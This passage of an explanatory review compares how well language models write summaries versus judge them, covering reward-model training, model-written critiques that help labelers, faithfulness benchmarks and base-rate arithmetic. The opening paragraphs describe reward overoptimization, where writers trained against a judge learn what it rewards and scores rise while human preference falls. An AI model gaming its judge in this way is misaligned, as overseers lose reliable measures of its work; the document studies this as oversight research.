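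Such biases matter more when a model is trained to score well with the judge. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarization models against an earlier reward model, optimizing some more heavily than others. People liked the summaries more after light training but less after heavier training, even though the reward model predicted they would keep liking them more. Eventually, the summaries it scored highest tended to be the ones people liked least.

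Motwani and colleagues found the same problem with stories in 2026. When a judge scored stories against a fixed list of criteria, the scores rose steadily during training, but the stories' win rate in comparisons stopped rising. Adding a new criterion every 100 steps, and having the judge compare stories instead of scoring them, sustained the improvement for more than 1,000 steps. So a judge that ranks ordinary summaries well may rank badly once a writer has learned what it rewards.

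### Small judges for large writers

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the same Reddit posts to study why training through a reward model works so well. This success is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the choices it was trained on. In theory, a model that learns to write summaries directly from those choices should do equally well.

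In their experiments, training the writer through a reward model still worked better than training it directly on the choices, with the same data, starting model and training algorithm. The writer produced 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the writer learned from the best and the worst. This even improved writers that had already learned directly from the same choices. Giving the writer nearly three times as many posts to practise on hardly helped, so the extra practice doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

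Their explanation is that a judge is simpler to learn than a writer. Once training finds a simple judge that fits people's choices, it only has to search among the writers that judge would rate highest, a much smaller set than all possible writers.

In an experiment offered as evidence that judging summaries is easier than writing them, reward models of different sizes picked the best of many summaries. A judge much smaller than the writer picked about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger judge did no better. If a small model can judge a large model's summaries, judging takes less computation than writing, although the small model still has to process the whole post.

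Another possible reason is that people's preferences between short summaries depend largely on things a small model can pick up, such as length and fluency, which would leave a larger judge little to add. However, Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the reward model's size raised its agreement with labelers by about 1.8 percentage points, or roughly 11 points from their smallest model to their largest. Both findings can be right, because agreeing with labelers on a pair is a different test from picking one good summary out of many. Neither shows whether a small judge could notice that a report withdrew its load test 200 paragraphs later.

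### Writing, judging and naming the flaw

Saunders and colleagues compared writing and judging more directly. Each of their summaries answered a question about one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. They trained one model to write, judge and critique summaries, so the judge had learned from the same material as the writer.

They then measured writing by the average quality of one summary. To measure judging, they had the model write two summaries, estimate how likely each was to contain a flaw, and keep the one it judged better. To measure criticizing, they had the model critique each summary, had people decide whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and kept the summary with the less serious flaw.

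Except for models too weak to do a task at all, models could use either their judgments or their critiques to pick better summaries than they wrote on average. Judgments worked better than critiques, and the gap did not close in larger models. So the models could often identify the worse summary without naming a flaw that people accepted. They may have done this partly by recognizing the styles of particular labelers, some of whom wrote weaker summaries.

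A judge that only reports that a summary is probably flawed leaves a person to search the source for the flaw.

### Helping people find flaws

In another experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in summaries of texts 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long. Some labelers saw eight critiques written by a model, and others worked alone. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for labelers who worked alone.

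To check whether people were accepting bad critiques, the researchers included summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques. The writers also judged whether the flaws labelers reported were real. They accepted 73% of those reported without critiques and 71% of those reported with them, so critiques did not make labelers noticeably more likely to report flaws that weren't real.

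Labelers took about as long with critiques as without them, even though they had eight critiques to read and wrote down more flaws. This fits the prediction that a reported flaw is quick to confirm. But even with critiques, they missed more than half of the hidden flaws, even though the texts take perhaps 15 minutes to read. This may be partly because labelers were instructed to read only as much of the text as they needed.

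Most of the model's critiques were about missing content, which is surprising given that the judges overlooked omissions in clinical notes. The model may have noticed omissions because each question said what its summary should cover. For example, one summary answered a question about a story's setting by describing a medieval kingdom, and a critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

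### What a positive gap says about cost

A positive gap means only that a judge picks better than chance. Suppose 60% of a model's summaries are faithful, and the model writes two. Both are faithful 36% of the time, one is faithful 48% of the time and neither is faithful 16% of the time. If the judge picks the faithful one from a mixed pair with probability $a$, the chosen summary is faithful with probability

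$$0.36 + 0.48a.$$

Choosing between two summaries by coin flip yields a faithful one 60% of the time, the same as writing a single summary. A judge that is right on 60% of mixed pairs, where only one summary is faithful, raises this to about 65%. Even a perfect judge reaches only 84%, because neither summary is faithful in the remaining pairs.

The formula doesn't include cost, and this method always costs more than writing one summary. At the Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, one summary of a 100,000-token source costs 84 cents. Writing two summaries from a stored reading of the source and judging both costs about $1.20. The extra 36 cents may be well spent, but that wouldn't show that judging a summary takes less work than writing one.

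Saunders and colleagues made one comparison using roughly equal amounts of computation. Models chose the best of several critiques of a summary, then revised the summary to fix the flaw it identified. This worked about as well as writing eight new summaries and keeping the best. Revising the summary eight times without any critique and keeping the best revision may have worked better still. Critiques helped people, but it isn't clear that they were the best use of a model's computation.

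### How well models detect unfaithful summaries

Choosing between two summaries is easier than saying whether one summary is faithful. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *SUMMEDITS*, built an early test of the harder task. They took summaries from ten fields, ranging from news to Shakespeare, that annotators had found faithful, and had a model make small edits. The annotators then decided whether each edited summary was still faithful. GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 82.4% on this test, compared with an estimated 90.9% for people.

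When GPT-4 also received the original faithful summary, its score rose to 88.9%. Comparing the two summaries shows which words to question, so the judge no longer has to check every claim with equal care. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be finding which words to check.

Many of these edits were fairly obvious, with several changes in one summary. *SummExecEdit* (Thorat, Laban and Wu, 2024) made the test harder by having models replace a single phrase. In results revised in May 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of more than 20 models, with an accuracy of about 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model accepted the same 60 unfaithful summaries as faithful.

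Explaining what was wrong with a summary was even harder than flagging it as unfaithful. Claude 3 Opus flagged 67% of the unfaithful summaries, but its combined score for flagging a summary and explaining the error was 0.49, the best of any model. The most common mistake in the explanations was identifying an unrelated part of the summary as the error. Three years earlier, Saunders and colleagues had found the same gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it.

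Models released since then do better on some tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated pairs of notes on single consultations and nearly always gave the lower score to the note with a false statement, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still struggled with summaries of long fiction in the *LongNovel* test. The explanations predict this pattern, but the two tests differ in too many ways to show that length is the cause. Neither test included the strongest models of late 2026.

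### Why the two rates can't be subtracted

Subtracting how often a model writes faithful summaries from how often it judges summaries correctly may mislead, because the two rates measure different things. Laban and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on both tasks. Annotators found 17.8% of the summaries it wrote unfaithful and 82.2% faithful. When it judged edited summaries, its balanced accuracy was 71.3%. By subtraction, it was about 11 points worse at judging than at writing.

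However, the two figures are on different scales. A judge that passed every summary without reading it would judge 82.2% of GPT-3.5-turbo's own summaries correctly, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

We can also ask what would happen if GPT-3.5-turbo screened its own summaries. Suppose it caught 71.3% of the unfaithful ones and passed 71.3% of the faithful ones. Among those it passed, the share of unfaithful summaries would be

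$$\frac{0.178 \times 0.287}{0.178 \times 0.287 + 0.822 \times 0.713} \approx 0.08.$$

Screening would raise the share of faithful summaries from 82% to 92%, but it would also discard 29% of the good summaries. Measured this way, the same two figures that seemed to show a deficit of 11 points give a positive gap of about 10.

This calculation assumes that the model would judge its own summaries as well as it judged the edited ones, which is doubtful. Whatever led it to write an error may also lead it to accept it. But the edited summaries came from a process meant to produce errors, some of which may be harder to spot than the ones a model makes by accident.

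The mix of faithful and unfaithful summaries matters just as much. The small Llama 3.1 8B model caught 87% of the errors in the harder test by Thorat and colleagues, more than any other model. But it was right on only 54% of all summaries, which means it also rejected about 80% of the faithful ones. If nearly all the summaries had been unfaithful, it would have looked like an excellent judge.

The opposite problem arises as writers improve, because a larger share of a judge's alarms are false. In the review of AI-written chart summaries that Lin and colleagues cite, at most about 3% of the summaries contained an unsupported statement. At that 3% rate, suppose a judge catches 90% of the unfaithful summaries and wrongly rejects 10% of the faithful ones. Then 78% of its alarms are false, and a busy clinician may soon ignore them. Yet only about 0.3% of the summaries it passes are unfaithful,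 so it works well as a filter.

### When the labels are wrong

Both rates also depend on people having labeled the summaries correctly. Laban and colleagues examined AggreFact, an older collection of news summaries. An annotator read GPT-4's reasons for calling 101 summaries unfaithful when the collection had labeled them faithful. In 80 cases the reasons were at least partly right. So at least 6% of the labels in the collection were wrong, and GPT-4 had been marked wrong in those cases for finding errors that people had missed.

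This check could not find errors that GPT-4 and the labels both missed, because nobody reviewed the summaries that both called faithful. Subbiah and colleagues found many errors that careful readers had overlooked in one-page stories. If people miss errors, they underestimate the writer's error rate and overrate a judge that misses the same errors.

Even people who have read the source can disagree about some labels. Thorat and colleagues give an example from *Coriolanus* where an edit changes "an enemy to the people and his country" to "a traitor to the people and his country". They count this as an error because "traitor" is a stronger word. Many readers would accept the change, and in Shakespeare's play a tribune does call Coriolanus a traitor to the people, though perhaps not in the scene the summary covers. A judge that passed this summary has not clearly made a mistake.

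### Does judging need less search?

Motwani and colleagues argue that judging is generally easier than writing, because a writer has to search a vast space of possible answers while a judge only has to rate a given answer. They think the difference is largest in creative writing, where a good answer also has to be new. Their story-writing results support this. The story the model chose beat a single story even when it chose between only two, and the advantage grew each time the number of stories increased.

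This argument fits summaries badly, though it fits ranking better. A summary takes little search to write and doesn't need to be original, but certifying one requires searching the source for any passage that contradicts a claim or should have been included.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found tasks on which models gained nothing from judging their own answers. Each model wrote 128 answers to a question and scored every one. The researchers kept the high-scoring answers and measured how much more accurate they were than the full set. On 3,610 factual questions, a 72-billion-parameter model was right 41% of the time, and keeping only its high-scoring answers changed that by less than one percentage point. Smaller models did no better. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so asking it to check its answer adds little.

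Checking a finished grid in a small Sudoku puzzle is easy in theory, but only the largest models gained from it. The 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9% to 26% when it picked among its own attempts, while smaller models from the same family gained nothing. A task can therefore be easy to check in theory even when a particular model can't check it.

Neither case applies neatly to summaries. The factual questions tested memory, whereas someone judging a summary has the source. If judging a summary has little advantage over writing one, the reason must be something other than a missing fact.

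Davidson and colleagues found that even for remembered facts, the gap opens and closes during training. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognize the right cure before they could name it, so a gap opened, but it usually closed with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the gap reopened, because the models' ability to name the cure declined faster than their ability to recognize it.

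The researchers then taught the models a different cure. The models named only the new cure, but still accepted either one when asked about it. If a judge's memory works like this, it could pass a summary that gives an outdated answer, even when the source gives the current one. A gap measured in one model may also be missing from the next because the developer trained it for longer or on different material.

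The relative strength of the writer and the judge matters too. Pandit and colleagues hope that judges of mathematical proofs can be weaker than the models that write them, but the results of Song and colleagues are less encouraging. When they paired different models, the gain from judging rose with the judge's size and fell with the writer's, since stronger writers make errors that are harder to detect. A small judge didn't always help a large writer. This seems to conflict with what Swamy and colleagues found for Reddit summaries, but a judge of those summaries only has to predict which one people will like, rather than find an error as a judge of mathematics must.

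### Cost and accuracy together

None of these studies measured people's speed and accuracy at both writing and checking the same summaries. Stiennon and colleagues paid for thousands of hours of comparisons but had no equivalent set of written summaries. Saunders and colleagues timed people looking for flaws but didn't compare that time with how long they needed to write. Studies by Song and colleagues and by Motwani and colleagues measured how much better a model's chosen answers were, but on tasks other than summarizing.

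The closest work is by Laban and colleagues, who reported how long labeling took and how well the annotators agreed. They produced 6,348 labeled summaries in about 150 hours, or about 1.4 minutes each. Labeling a summary in an earlier collection had taken about 30 minutes. After the researchers removed borderline cases, the annotators agreed very well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92.

The annotators were this fast because they first read a text of at most about 2,000 words and certified one summary of it, then judged around 30 edited versions of that summary. For each version, they only had to decide whether a few changed words still matched a source they knew. This was the fastest accurate checking in any of these experiments, and it depended on a short source, one reading that served all the versions, and an already certified summary. The researchers did not record how long the annotators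 would have needed to write the summaries themselves.
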